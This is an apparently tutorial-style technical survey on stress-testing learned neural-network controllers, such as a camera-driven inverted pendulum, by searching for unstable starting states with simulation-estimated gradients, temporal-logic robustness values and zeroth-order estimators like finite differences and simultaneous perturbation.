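# Testing the stability of learned controllers with gradients estimated from simulation runs

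## The closed loop, its stability, and why its gradient must be estimated

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained to steer a machine. Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is physical or simulated. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds the other many times a second. This loop may recover from most disturbances but still become unstable when started from a few states that nobody tried during training. Stability testing is the search for those states, and for disturbances and parameter values that also make the loop unstable. The search is faster with a gradient, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the outcome responds to each input. Many simulators and all physical machines produce an outcome but no gradient, so the tester estimates one by comparing runs with slightly different inputs.

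### A pendulum balanced from camera images

Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, tested a loop with a very simple plant and a very large controller. The plant is an inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its lower end and falls over unless a motor holds it up. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity q. These two, together with the motor torque u, determine everything the rod does next. In steps of dt = 0.02 seconds the simulator computes

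θ(t+1) = θ(t) + q(t) dt

q(t+1) = q(t) + [(g/l) sin θ(t) − (μ/ml²) q(t) + (1/ml²) sat(u(t))] dt

where m and l are the rod's mass and length, g is gravity and μ is friction. Inside the bracket, gravity pulls the rod further from upright, friction slows it, and the motor pushes. The function sat clips the torque to what the motor can deliver.

The controller receives camera pictures instead of θ and q. At each step, a simulated camera takes a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels, and the network turns the last two pictures, 42,336 numbers in total, into a single torque. It needs two pictures because one shows the angle but not the speed. Havens and colleagues trained the network with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a controller by trial and reward.

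The plant follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), the camera produces y(t) = c(x(t)), and the controller computes u(t) = K(y(t), y(t−1), …). If f, c and K are fixed and contain no randomness, the starting state x(0) determines the whole trajectory. A run is one such trajectory from the start to a chosen horizon T. At the first step, the controller needs a previous picture but none exists, so the tester has to choose how to fill the memory and do it the same way in every run. For recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, set the memory to zero at the start.

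### Equilibrium, stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it reaches it. For the pendulum, this is the upright position at rest, provided the network outputs zero torque when given two pictures of an upright rod. Training does not guarantee this. If the network outputs a small torque there, the pendulum will at best settle slightly off vertical, and the tester should then measure distances from that point.

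The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it over time. This property is local and may hold only in a tiny neighbourhood. Its extent is the region of attraction, the set of all starting states x(0) for which the closed-loop state x(t) tends to the equilibrium as t grows without limit.

For the pendulum, physics alone limits this set. At an angle where the gravitational torque m g l sin θ exceeds the motor's limit, a rod released from rest begins to fall whatever torque the network commands. At smaller angles the result depends on the network, so a tester can learn something about the network by testing there.

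Lyapunov functions are the classical way to prove that a set of states lies inside the region of attraction. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Suppose the states where this number is below some level form a bounded region. If every step of the loop from a state in that region, other than the equilibrium, lowers the number, then every trajectory that starts there returns to the equilibrium.

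Havens and colleagues explain why it is hard to find a Lyapunov function for a large network. Methods based on semidefinite or mixed-integer programming need the equations of the loop and scale poorly to networks with many neurons. Other methods train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function, but they typically require the control action to depend only on the current state. A controller that compares two successive images does not meet that requirement.

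### The gradient of a run

To search by gradient, the tester first reduces a run to a single number, the test objective. For stability, one choice is the squared distance between the state at the horizon and the equilibrium. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the objective with respect to the inputs θ(0) and q(0), and it points in the direction that worsens the outcome fastest.

If every operation in the loop has a known derivative, the gradient can be computed with the chain rule. At each time step t, the Jacobian matrix A(t) describes how small changes in the current state affect the next state. The product A(T−1) ⋯ A(1) A(0) describes how small changes in the initial state affect the final state. Back-propagation starts with the derivative of the objective with respect to the final state and multiplies it by the transpose of A(T−1), then by the transpose of A(T−2), and so on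 down to A(0).

The loop x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) is a simple example with one state. Starting from x(0) = 1, the state after ten steps is 0.349, and the outcome, its square, is 0.122. Back-propagation starts with the derivative of the square, 2 × 0.349 = 0.697, and multiplies it by 0.9 once for each step to get 0.243. A tester who does not know the factor 0.9 can run the loop from 1 and from 1.01, divide the change in the outcome by 0.01, and get 0.244. An estimate like this, which uses only outcomes, is called a zeroth-order estimate.

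Where back-propagation works, it takes little computation. Nesterov (2011) states in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that computing the whole gradient takes at most four times as much computation as the function itself, for any function that consists of explicit differentiable operations. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that supply such derivatives, that back-propagation also takes memory, because the backward pass needs the states of the forward run in reverse order and the program must store or recompute them. Applying the chain rule forward in time avoids this storage, but the computation grows with the number of inputs. The pendulum has only two, so this is manageable. Its gradient is estimated because the operations inside the loop are hard to access, not because the exact gradient would take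 too long to compute.

### Where back-propagation fails

Under the black-box assumption, as defined in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), the tester can only pass inputs to the simulator and observe its outputs. The clearest example is compiled software without source code. Nesterov adds old programs that would be too expensive or impossible to modify, and notes that a qualified programmer's time is often worth more than the computing time that derivatives would save.

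Two simulators can model the same physics even if only one of them computes gradients. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists MuJoCo and Bullet, two widely used physics engines, among the traditional simulators that users combine with finite differences, which estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time and comparing the runs. MuJoCo MJX, a version of MuJoCo built on the JAX programming framework, computes gradients through its own operations, according to *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* (2024).

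Rendered images are a second obstacle. Havens and colleagues treat the map from the pendulum's state to its pixels as unknown. They point out that fitting a model to this map may not be feasible, and that back-propagating through so many pixels would take a lot of computation even if it were. Differentiable rendering can provide gradients through images, and Shu and colleagues describe it as a mature field with its own methods for handling the edges where one object hides another. But a tester who wants those gradients still has to rebuild the scene in a differentiable renderer.

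Havens and colleagues also cite the controller's use of past observations as a reason why back-propagation may fail. That reason is weak on its own, because one can add the memory to the state and apply the chain rule to the enlarged loop. Yaghoubi and Fainekos do essentially this with recurrent networks. They don't need the loop's equations, only linear approximations of it that modelling tools such as Simulink can extract, hence "gray-box" in their title. Memory becomes a serious obstacle when the stored observations are images from a renderer that doesn't provide derivatives.

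Contact causes a different problem, because a program may return a gradient that is useless. *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* describes a contact point that jumps from one corner of an object to another after a slight turn. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that such discontinuities produce erroneous gradients, and that contact gradients are zero as long as the objects do not touch. The derivative therefore contains no information about an obstacle that a robot arm misses by a millimetre. Comparing two runs a finite distance apart can reveal the collision if one of them hits. That is one reason to estimate gradients even when exact ones are available, and Shu and colleagues review evidence that zeroth-order methods can outperform simulator gradients in some regimes. According to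 *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024), it was still unclear how much the simplified contact models in these simulators degrade the gradients.

Back-propagation cannot be used on real hardware. In *Control of Complex Dynamic Systems by Neural Networks*, Spall and Cristion explain why for a neural network that controls a plant with unknown equations. The derivative of the error with respect to a network weight is the effect of the weight on the control signal times the effect of the control signal on the plant. The network's equations give the first factor, but the second requires the plant's unknown equations. A derivative with respect to the starting state requires the same unknown factor at every time step.

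One can train a model of the plant and differentiate it, but this gives the model's gradient, not the plant's. In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) warns that gradient-based algorithms become unreliable when the model is poor, but he generally recommends using a direct gradient when one is conveniently and reliably available.

### One bad run and any number of good ones

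The claim being tested is that every starting state in a given set returns to the equilibrium. One counterexample refutes it, but finding a thousand starting states that do return does not prove it, because the set contains infinitely many others.

A grid of 100 by 100 starting states, with angle and velocity each between −2 and 2, has a spacing of about 0.04. Even if all 10,000 runs succeed, a pocket of failures narrower than the spacing can still lie between the grid points. Havens and colleagues also tested a cart that balances a pole with two links, which has six state variables. A grid with 100 values for each would take 10¹² runs, or more than thirty years at a millisecond per run. A proof based on successful runs also needs a guarantee about the states in between, such as a limit on how fast the outcome can change from one starting state to the next, and the outcomes alone do not provide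 one.

In the search, too, refuting the claim is easier than confirming it. Havens and colleagues note that a single start whose final distance exceeds a chosen threshold refutes the claim, so an imperfect search may be enough. Confirming it, even for a finite horizon, requires knowing the largest final distance over the entire set. The final distance is in general not a concave function of the start, so a gradient search can stop at a lower peak. They recommend searching from several random starting points and treat the largest distance found as an approximation, without a guarantee.

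A failed run also leaves some doubt, though less than a successful one. A rod that is far from upright when the run ends might have recovered a second later, so the run can refute the claim that the controller rights the rod within that time, but not the claim that it would do so eventually.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification by their guarantees. Verification aims to prove that a system meets its specification. Model checking, a central verification technique, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the specification or produces a counterexample, an input whose run violates it. Falsification only searches for a counterexample, and failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification.

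Testers accept a weaker result than proof because proof is often out of reach. Yaghoubi and Fainekos wrote in 2018 that formal verification could not yet handle control systems with networks more general than feed-forward ones, which have no memory. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that white-box methods use knowledge of a system's internals to prove safety, while black-box methods don't need that knowledge and generally scale to larger systems. It also notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. A gradient search for a starting state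 from which the system diverges addresses the first.

### How the methods reached the closed loop

People have estimated slopes from experiments since at least the early 1950s. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a procedure for finding the input at which an experiment's average response reaches a given value when the response function is unknown. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, adapted the idea to finding the input with the largest average response. Their scheme, restated in *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, handles one variable. It takes a noisy observation on either side of the current point, moves towards the higher one, and repeats.

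This takes many observations when there are many variables, because each variable needs its own pair. James Spall's *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) introduced an estimate that moves all variables at once in a random direction and needs only two observations, however many variables there are. In an early application to control, Spall and Cristion trained a network with 332 weights to steer a simulated noisy plant. For one gradient, two-sided finite differences need 664 measurements, while an average over four random directions needs eight. The long-run tracking errors were 0.33 and 0.32 respectively, against a minimum of 0.25 set by the noise. Spall and Cristion did not try to make the controller fail.

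Elsewhere, by Nesterov's account, methods that optimise without derivatives almost vanished from practice for decades after automatic differentiation, established in the early 1980s, seemed to remove the last argument for them. In theoretical work, he replaced the function by its average over randomly chosen nearby points, which has a gradient even where the function has a kink. He showed that for convex problems the resulting methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. Nesterov and Spokoiny published the journal version under the same title in 2017.

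The technique was also used in computer security in 2017. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used only an image classifier's confidence scores to search for barely visible changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it. A picture for the network Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient by two-sided differences takes 536,406 evaluations. At ten milliseconds each, a single step would take about an hour and a half, so Chen and colleagues updated small batches of pixels instead. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimated the gradient from random directions and used it in projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest allowed picture.

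In 2022, Havens and colleagues applied this attack to stability, replacing the picture with the starting state and the classifier with the entire closed loop, including the camera and network. This makes the problem much smaller. The pendulum's outcome depends on only two numbers, however many pixels pass through the loop, so estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time, which was impractical for Inception-v3, takes three runs. But a disturbance that can change at every step has a number of coordinates proportional to the length of the run, and Havens and colleagues expect scaling problems when searching for disturbances.

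## Turning stability and safety into a number to maximise

Whether a system returns to equilibrium is a yes-or-no property defined over infinite time. To search with gradients, the tester has to replace it with a numerical test objective that can be computed from a finite run.

### A finite-horizon test for stability

Let g(t, ξ) be the state at time t of the run that starts from ξ, in coordinates where the equilibrium is zero. Let S be the set of starting states that the controller should handle, such as all states within a distance r of the equilibrium. S lies inside the region of attraction exactly when

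max over ξ in S of [ lim sup |g(t, ξ)|² as t → ∞ ] = 0.

The limit superior is the highest level that the squared distance keeps coming back to, however long one waits. It is zero only if the state converges, and the maximum demands this of every start in S. Havens and colleagues replace this condition with one that finite runs can check:

max over ξ in S of |g(T, ξ)|² ≤ δ,

where T is a long horizon and δ a small tolerance. The test objective is then L_T(ξ) = |g(T, ξ)|². For the pendulum, this sum adds squared radians to squared radians per second, so the tester should first scale the coordinates so that equal numbers are about equally bad.

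The starts with L_T(ξ) ≤ δ form an approximate region of attraction R(T, δ). A lemma by Havens and colleagues links it to the true region R. Fix δ and collect the starts whose runs stay within the tolerance at every time from T onwards. This collection grows as T grows, because a later deadline is easier to meet. The set that it grows towards shrinks as δ gets smaller, and in the limit only R remains:

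R = lim (δ → 0) lim inf (T → ∞) R(T, δ).

This is the definition of convergence, rewritten for sets. It shows that the approximation is sound in principle, but it gives no estimate of the error for a particular T and δ. The lemma also concerns runs that stay within the tolerance from T onwards, whereas the test checks only the state at T. A loop that has settled into a lopsided oscillation may be within the tolerance at T and outside it half a second later. Recording the largest squared norm over the last part of the run catches most such cases without extra runs.

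### A two-state example with an exact solution

The size of the error is easiest to see in a system that can be solved by hand. Havens and colleagues use a family of such systems as a benchmark, and its simplest useful member has two states:

dx/dt = −(1 − x'Mx) x, with M = diag(4, 1), so that x'Mx = 4x₁² + x₂².

The equation describes the whole closed loop, with the controller already included. The velocity always points along x, so the state moves on a straight line through the origin. Write s for x'Mx. Its rate of change is

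ds/dt = 2x'M dx/dt = −2s(1 − s).

s falls to zero if it starts below 1 and grows if it starts above 1. The region of attraction is therefore the inside of the ellipse 4x₁² + x₂² = 1, which reaches 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The largest circle that fits inside it has radius 0.5.

To find the state at time T, note that the logarithm of s/(1 − s) falls at the constant rate 2. After time T the ratio has shrunk by the factor c = exp(−2T), and solving for s gives s(T) = cs / (1 − (1 − c)s). Because the state stays on its line, |x|² changes by the same factor as s. Hence

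L_T(x) = |x|² c / (1 − (1 − c) x'Mx).

The gradient follows by differentiation. With D for the denominator, it is

∇L_T(x) = (2c/D) x + (2c(1 − c)|x|²/D²) Mx.

At x = (0.4, 0.2) and T = 2, the objective is 0.0110 and the gradient is (0.148, 0.035). The gradient points mostly along the first axis, towards the nearer side of the ellipse.

If the state starts outside the ellipse, D reaches zero at a finite time and the state goes to infinity. From (0.55, 0) this takes 0.88 seconds. The formula no longer applies after that, but at T = 2 it still returns −0.03, which would pass a check that only tests whether the value is below a tolerance. Simulators have the same problem when numbers overflow, so the tester must score every run that diverges or overflows as a failure.

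Now apply the test to a circle of radius r. Among starts at the same distance from the origin, L_T is largest where x'Mx is largest, which is on the first axis, where x'Mx = 4r². Setting L_T equal to δ there gives the largest radius that passes:

r² = δ / (c + 4δ(1 − c)).

| Tolerance δ | Horizon T | Largest radius that passes (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.417 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.4997 |
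| 0.25 | any | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.50001 |

Any δ above 0.25 gives a radius that is too large, whatever the horizon T. The velocity is zero on the ellipse, so the point (0.5, 0) never moves and its squared norm stays at 0.25. A start slightly further out moves away slowly at first, so its squared norm takes time to climb from just above 0.25 to δ. For any T, some starts outside the ellipse are close enough to it that their squared norm is still below δ at time T. With δ = 1 and T = 2, the start (0.503, 0) passes with a squared norm of 0.71, but the state goes to infinity 0.22 seconds later.

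With δ below 0.25, the test can instead reject starts that are inside the region of attraction. The start (0.4, 0.2) is inside it, but at T = 2 its squared norm is 0.0110, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01. By T = 5 it has dropped to 0.00003. The lemma lets T grow before δ shrinks because, by the formula for r², lowering δ towards zero at a fixed T shrinks the accepted circle to a point.

### Choosing the tolerance and the horizon

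A theorem by Serry and Liu (2024), in *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, gives a rule for choosing δ. Suppose someone has already certified a small set around the equilibrium, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, respects the limits on the state, and converges. Then a starting state is in the safe region of attraction exactly when its run eventually reaches this set without breaking the limits on the way. δ should therefore be small enough for the ball |x|² ≤ δ to fit inside the certified set. In the two-state example, every circle with a radius below 0.5 is such a set, because the norm falls everywhere inside it except at the origin. The threshold of 0.25 comes from squaring 0.5.

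The certified set can be much smaller than the region of attraction. A region proved with a Lyapunov function is enough, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls such a region an inner estimate. A network that steers by camera may not have even a small certified set. The tester then has to choose δ by judgement, and can check the choice by letting some of the accepted runs continue for much longer.

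For a cart that balances a single pole, Havens and colleagues used T = 200 steps and δ = 0.1, which allows a final distance of 0.32 from the equilibrium. The largest balls that passed had radii of 0.18 for a controller that takes the state as input and 0.28 for one that takes images, so a run could end further from the equilibrium than it started and still pass. Both balls contained some starts outside the true region. Havens and colleagues attribute this to the finite-horizon approximation or to a search that stopped at a local maximum.

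On the benchmark family, with δ = 0.01 and T = 10 seconds, their radii were again slightly too large. They attribute this to δ, but by the closed form, which holds for every positive definite M, the ratio of the accepted radius to the true one is at most 1/√(1 − c). At ten seconds c is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the tolerance can inflate the radius by no more than one part in a billion. A more likely cause is that the search missed the worst direction.

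A longer horizon T makes the test more accurate but the gradient smaller. At (0.4, 0.2) the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 370 between T = 2 and T = 5. A sensible T is long enough for ordinary good runs to settle well inside the tolerance, but not much longer.

Simulations can also run without a fixed horizon. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) simulates 50,000 starting states to obtain a reference map of the region, running each simulation until the state converges or leaves the allowed set. This removes the need to choose T, but each run produces only a label recording which outcome occurred. The label is the same for neighbouring starting states almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide a search.

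### Safety requirements and their robustness value

A run can return to equilibrium and still do damage on the way, for example if the rod swings into an obstacle. Engineers often write requirements on the whole course of a run in signal temporal logic, a notation that combines inequalities on signals with time limits. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain it with a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The requirement "the speed must not exceed 120 at any time during the first 20 seconds" becomes

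G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120),

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every time in the interval. Its counterpart F, "eventually", means at some time in the interval.

Each formula has a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. Its size is the margin. One computes ρ from the inside of the formula outwards, using rules that Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, list in full:

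| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| an inequality h(x) ≥ 0 at time t | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of the value of φ over the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of the value of φ over the interval |

Another operator, "until", nests a minimum inside a maximum. For the car, the inequality is 120 − speed ≥ 0, so ρ is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two runs. In one, the driver gives full throttle at the start and then releases it. The speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly afterwards, so ρ = 0.42 and the run satisfies the requirement. In the other, the driver gives full throttle throughout. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so ρ = −0.21 and the run is a counterexample.

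Falsification tools minimise ρ. To make the stability and safety tests both maximisation problems, the tester can maximise −ρ instead and stop when it becomes positive. The stability test fits this scheme because the formula G[T,T] (|x|² ≤ δ) has robustness δ − L_T. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) gives a stricter formula for settling, which nests an "always" inside an "eventually" to require that a signal come within 5% of its target by a deadline and stay there.

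### Corners in the robustness value

Minimum and maximum operations put corners in ρ. Suppose a run has two dangerous moments and a disturbance w changes their margins to 1 − w and 1 + w. If the requirement covers both moments, ρ is the smaller margin, 1 − |w|, and its slope jumps from +1 to −1 at w = 0. Moving w in either direction from 0 lowers ρ, but two runs at equal distances on either side give the same ρ. A two-sided difference is therefore exactly zero, and the search stays at w = 0.

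If the requirement needs only one of the two moments to go well, ρ is the larger margin, 1 + |w|. The corner is now at the lowest point, w = 0. The slope is just as steep near the corner as it is further away, so a search with fixed steps jumps back and forth across that point.

Reducing a run to one number also loses information. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) points out that the value of a long run may depend on a single sample of the signal. The derivatives with respect to the other samples are then zero, so another moment that is almost as dangerous has no influence on the gradient.

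**Smooth approximations** round off the corners. The usual one replaces the minimum of m numbers a₁, …, aₘ with

−(1/k) ln( exp(−k a₁) + … + exp(−k aₘ) ).

The smallest number dominates the sum, and more strongly when k is larger. A small k gives a smooth but inaccurate objective. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice in deep learning of raising k during the optimisation, so that the approximation is most accurate towards the end. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula without the leading minus sign, so anyone who copies it from there has to restore it.

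The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most ln(m)/k below it, according to *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020). For two equal margins of 1 and k = 10, it gives 0.93. For a signal with 1,000 samples and the same k, the error can reach 0.69, which is more than the car's margin of 0.42 in the run that stayed below the limit. The smooth value can therefore be negative for a run that satisfies the requirement. Someone designing a controller may welcome this bias, because a positive smooth value guarantees that the requirement holds, but it produces false counterexamples in testing.

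With a maximum, the corresponding formula gives a value that is too high, which can hide a real violation. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) corrects this for two terms by subtracting ln(2)/k. A tester can more simply compute the exact ρ from the recorded run, without simulating anything again, and should use only that value to decide whether the run counts as a failure.

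**The critical-point surrogate** avoids the minimum altogether. It grew out of work by Abbas and Fainekos (2013), in *Computing descent direction of MTL robustness for non-linear systems*, on finding directions in which the robustness value falls. Suppose the requirement is to stay out of an unsafe set U, and ρ is the smallest distance between the trajectory and U. After a run, the tester notes the critical time t*, at which the state came closest to U, and the critical point z*, the point of U nearest to the state at that moment. Both then stay fixed while the search lowers

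J = ½ |x(t*) − z*|²,

which is the form that Yaghoubi and Fainekos use for loops with neural networks. J depends on the state at one known time, so it is as smooth as the simulator allows.

Lowering J is certain to lower ρ, and the proof takes one line. Let x be the old trajectory and y a new one with a smaller J. Then

ρ(y) ≤ distance from y(t*) to U ≤ |y(t*) − z*| < |x(t*) − z*| = ρ(x).

The first inequality holds because ρ(y) is the minimum over all times, the second because z* is a point in U, and the last because J has decreased. After each successful step, the tester recomputes t* and z*, since a different time may now be the most dangerous.

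For the car's near miss, t* is 20 seconds and z* is a speed of 120, so J is half the square of 0.42, or 0.09. The surrogate also lets the search move from w = 0, where it was stuck. The two moments tie there, and the tester picks one, say the one with margin 1 − w. That margin has a slope of −1, so the search increases w and ρ falls.

The proof relies on ρ being a minimum over time. With "eventually", ρ is a maximum, so if the search lowers the value at the best moment, another moment can take its place and leave ρ as high as before. Nested formulas also need care. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0), which requires that at every time in the first ten seconds, x is non-negative at some point between one and three seconds later. In their run, the outer operator has its minimum at 2 seconds, but the signal at 3 seconds determines ρ. Lowering the signal there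 reduces ρ from 0.6 to 0.54. A program that reports the outer time would direct the search to the wrong moment.

When gradients are estimated by comparing runs, the surrogate is the better default for "always" requirements. It doesn't need a value for k, and all the runs used for one gradient are compared at the same moment. Smoothing is more useful when several moments are about equally dangerous, or when the formula contains an "eventually".

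### What to search over

The same objective can depend on the starting state, the parameters of the plant, or disturbances during the run. For estimating a gradient, these differ mainly in how many coordinates they have. If the tester changes one coordinate at a time, estimating a gradient in n coordinates takes n + 1 runs.

| Search variable | Example | Coordinates | Runs per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
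| starting state | pendulum, angle and velocity | 2 | 3 |
| starting state | cart with a two-link pole | 6 | 7 |
| plant parameters | pendulum's mass, length and friction | 3 | 4 |
| input signals set at a few times | car, 7 throttle and 3 brake values | 10 | 11 |
| torque disturbance at every step | pendulum, 10 s in steps of 0.02 s | 500 | 501 |
| disturbance of every pixel at every step | the same 10 s, seen by the camera | 10,584,000 | 10,584,001 |

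Estimating a gradient over starting states and parameters takes few runs, so the tester can search over both together. For the pendulum, this means five coordinates and six runs per gradient. Changing a parameter may also move the equilibrium, in which case the tester should measure distances from the new position. The method is impractical for the last row of the table, where one gradient would take almost three hours even at a millisecond per run.

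Searching over disturbances becomes practical when a few numbers describe the whole signal. The tester chooses values at a few control points, and the program interpolates between them, as in the car example. The number of coordinates is then the total number of control points, plus the number of starting-state variables if those may also vary.

Using only a few control points to describe an input limits what the search can find. In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) construct a case in which an input violates the requirement only if it jumps from a low to a high value between times 0.51 and 0.55 of a run of length 1. A coarse, evenly spaced set of control points has none in that window, so a search over their values cannot find the violation. Silvetti and colleagues therefore let the times of the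 control points vary as well. This gives each control point two coordinates instead of one, but a few points can then describe a sudden change wherever it occurs. The search begins with constant signals and adds control points only while it has not found enough counterexamples.

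## Choosing a gradient estimator and counting its runs

Every estimate of the gradient is built from slopes. The tester picks a direction u, runs the closed loop from x and from x + hu, and divides the change in the test objective L by the perturbation size h:

q(u) = [L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h.

This number approximates ∇L(x)·u, the slope of L along u. A two-sided slope puts one run on each side of x:

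q(u) = [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / (2h).

Estimators differ in the directions they use and in how they combine the slopes into a vector. Simulator noise limits how small h can be, but the tester can choose the directions independently of h.

### One coordinate at a time

Forward differences use the coordinate axes as directions. With eᵢ as the unit vector along the i-th axis, the i-th entry of the estimate is

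ĝᵢ = [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)] / h.

All n entries share the run from x, so the estimate takes n + 1 runs. Central differences use the two-sided slope instead,

ĝᵢ = [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / (2h),

and take 2n runs because the entries share none.

The extra runs make the estimate more accurate. By Taylor's theorem, a forward difference is off by about h/2 times the second derivative along the axis. In a central difference the second-derivative terms cancel, which leaves an error of about h²/6 times the third derivative. The two-state example shows the effect at x = (0.3, 0.3), with T = 2 and h = 0.01:

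| Gradient | First entry | Second entry | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.0446 | 0.0259 | none |
| forward differences | 0.0474 | 0.0266 | 3 |
| central differences | 0.0448 | 0.0259 | 4 |

The relative error, which is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true gradient, is 5.6% for forward differences and 0.3% for central differences. However, the fourth run adds little for choosing a search direction, because the forward estimate already points within one degree of the true gradient. Central differences are more useful where the gradient is small. The forward error depends on the curvature, so it can stay the same size while the gradient shrinks, until it dominates the estimate.

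### Any set of independent directions

The directions don't have to be the axes. Linear interpolation takes n linearly independent directions u₁, …, uₙ and finds the vector ĝ that reproduces all n measured slopes:

uᵢ·ĝ = q(uᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

These are n linear equations in n unknowns, and the estimate takes n + 1 runs, the same number as forward differences. If the directions are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one, the solution is the sum of the vectors q(uᵢ)uᵢ. Forward differences are the special case in which the uᵢ are the axes.

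*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives the reuse of earlier runs as the main reason for using other directions. If some of those runs started close to the current point, the tester can keep them and replace only one or a few.

The drawback is that directions left over from earlier steps may be nearly parallel. Let Q be the matrix whose rows are the uᵢ. The error bound of Berahas and colleagues contains the norm of Q⁻¹ as a factor, which equals one for orthonormal directions. For two unit vectors only 0.1 radians apart, it is 14, so a 1% error in the slopes can become a 14% error in the gradient. A program that reuses runs should therefore check this norm and add a new direction when it gets large.

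### All coordinates at once

Simultaneous perturbation is Spall's two-run method from 1992. The tester tosses a coin for each coordinate to get a vector Δ with entries +1 or −1, and computes

ĝᵢ = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ).

The numerator is the same for every i, and only the division by Δᵢ differs. Let g be the true gradient. For small h, the difference between the two runs, divided by 2h, is g₁Δ₁ + … + gₙΔₙ. Dividing by Δᵢ gives gᵢ plus a sum of terms gⱼΔⱼ/Δᵢ for the other coordinates. Each of those terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero over many coin tosses.

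They do not vanish in a single estimate. At x = (0.3, 0.3) in the two-state example, the estimate has only two possible values. If the two coins agree, it is (0.0708, 0.0708). If they disagree, it is (0.0188, −0.0188), whose second entry has the wrong sign. The error in each estimate is about as large as the gradient itself, but the average of the two, (0.0448, 0.0260), is almost exact.

Both estimates still point uphill, and this is true in general. When h is small and the entries of Δ are ±1, the estimate is (g·Δ)Δ. Its dot product with the true gradient g is (g·Δ)², which is never negative, so a sufficiently small step along the estimate doesn't lower the objective, except for effects of curvature and noise.

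The division restricts the choice of Δ. *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations* explains that the inverse of each entry must have finite moments, which rules out the Gaussian and uniform distributions because they put too much probability near zero. Dividing by an entry of 0.001 would multiply the numerator by a thousand.

### Random directions and smoothing

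Multiplying by the direction instead of dividing by it removes that restriction. **Gaussian smoothing** draws N directions whose entries are independent standard normal numbers and averages:

ĝ = (1/N) [q(u₁)u₁ + … + q(u_N)u_N].

The estimate takes N + 1 runs with one-sided slopes and 2N with two-sided slopes. As N grows, it converges to the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average of L(x + hu) over all u. Nesterov used this average for functions with kinks, and it has a gradient even if L has jumps.

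**Sphere smoothing** draws directions of length one, uniformly over all orientations, and uses

ĝ = (n/N) [q(u₁)u₁ + … + q(u_N)u_N].

The factor n is needed because a random unit vector has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along any given axis. The number of runs is the same as for Gaussian smoothing.

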